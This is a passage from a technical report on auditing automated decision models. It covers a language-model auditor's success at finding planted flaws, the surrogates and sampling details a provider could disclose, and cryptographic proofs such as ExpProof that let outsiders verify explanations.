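| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |

All three misses were on the same logistic regression, so they are weak evidence about how fit and detection are related in general. But reproducing a model's predictions and detecting its flaws are different tasks. The missed flaw made a visuospatial disorder reduce the predicted risk of death. A formula can reproduce that perfectly with a negative weight, but the auditor has to recognise that the weight makes no medical sense. A high average fit can also hide a flaw that affects few people. One reversed effect changed the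 predictions for only about 1% of patients, although the auditor found it in all three runs.

Seeing the weights made little difference. For the two neural networks without flaws, the mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), Liu and Yang's earlier study of simulated networks, likewise found that the language model did as well with queries alone. Goyal and colleagues found that access was decisive for a different problem, that of a developer who gives false answers.

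### What a provider could disclose

A provider can fit many surrogates and publish whichever one makes its decisions look best. Outsiders could check a deduced reason more easily if the provider disclosed the surrogate, the sampling rule, and the surrogate's fidelity to f on the inputs the reason covers, and let them query f.

An outsider who has the surrogate can repeat the deduction without trusting the provider's solver. With the bank's tree, they could confirm that "late payment and high debts" is enough to produce the tree's decision, and they would also find the other reason, "late payment and low income". This would not check the bank's model itself.

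The sampling rule should specify the distribution, the number of samples and the random seed, so that an outsider can refit the surrogate and check whether other samples give different reasons. The auditor also needs to know how often different kinds of customer occur. Bressan and colleagues prove that even an auditor who knows the model completely may be unable to learn how often it gives a certain answer within each region, because that frequency also depends on the population.

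A sampling rule that the auditor can run is especially useful. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes a protocol for verifying a claimed average when the test cases come from a public generator that turns random bits into cases. The claim could be that f refuses a certain share of the applicants a reason covers. To verify the average to within a margin Δ, the model's owner evaluates a number of cases proportional to 1/Δ², but the auditor evaluates a number proportional to only 1/Δ. For a margin of one percentage point, that is 10,000 cases for the owner and 100 for the auditor, ignoring constant factors.

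The third disclosure is needed because overall fidelity guarantees little about a reason with low coverage, by the e/q bound. For "late payment and high debts", the bank should report a fidelity of 75%, not its tree's overall 94%. It should also report the number of tests, because even if 12 random covered inputs all agree with the reason, the true exception rate could still plausibly be as high as 22%.

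Query access lets an auditor check the reported figure, but only if the model that answers the queries also makes the decisions. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with cryptography. The provider publishes a commitment, a code that ties the provider to one set of weights without revealing them. With each decision, it sends a zero-knowledge proof that it used those weights to compute both the prediction and a LIME explanation correctly. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so neither can manipulate it. For neural networks with two layers of 16 units, generating a proof for standard LIME took at most about 1.5 minutes, and verifying it took at most about 0.12 seconds.

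A provider of deduced reasons would need a similar proof that it fitted the tree as declared. This would show that it followed the procedure, but the reason could still be false of f. ExpProof also does not protect against a model trained by its owner to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations.
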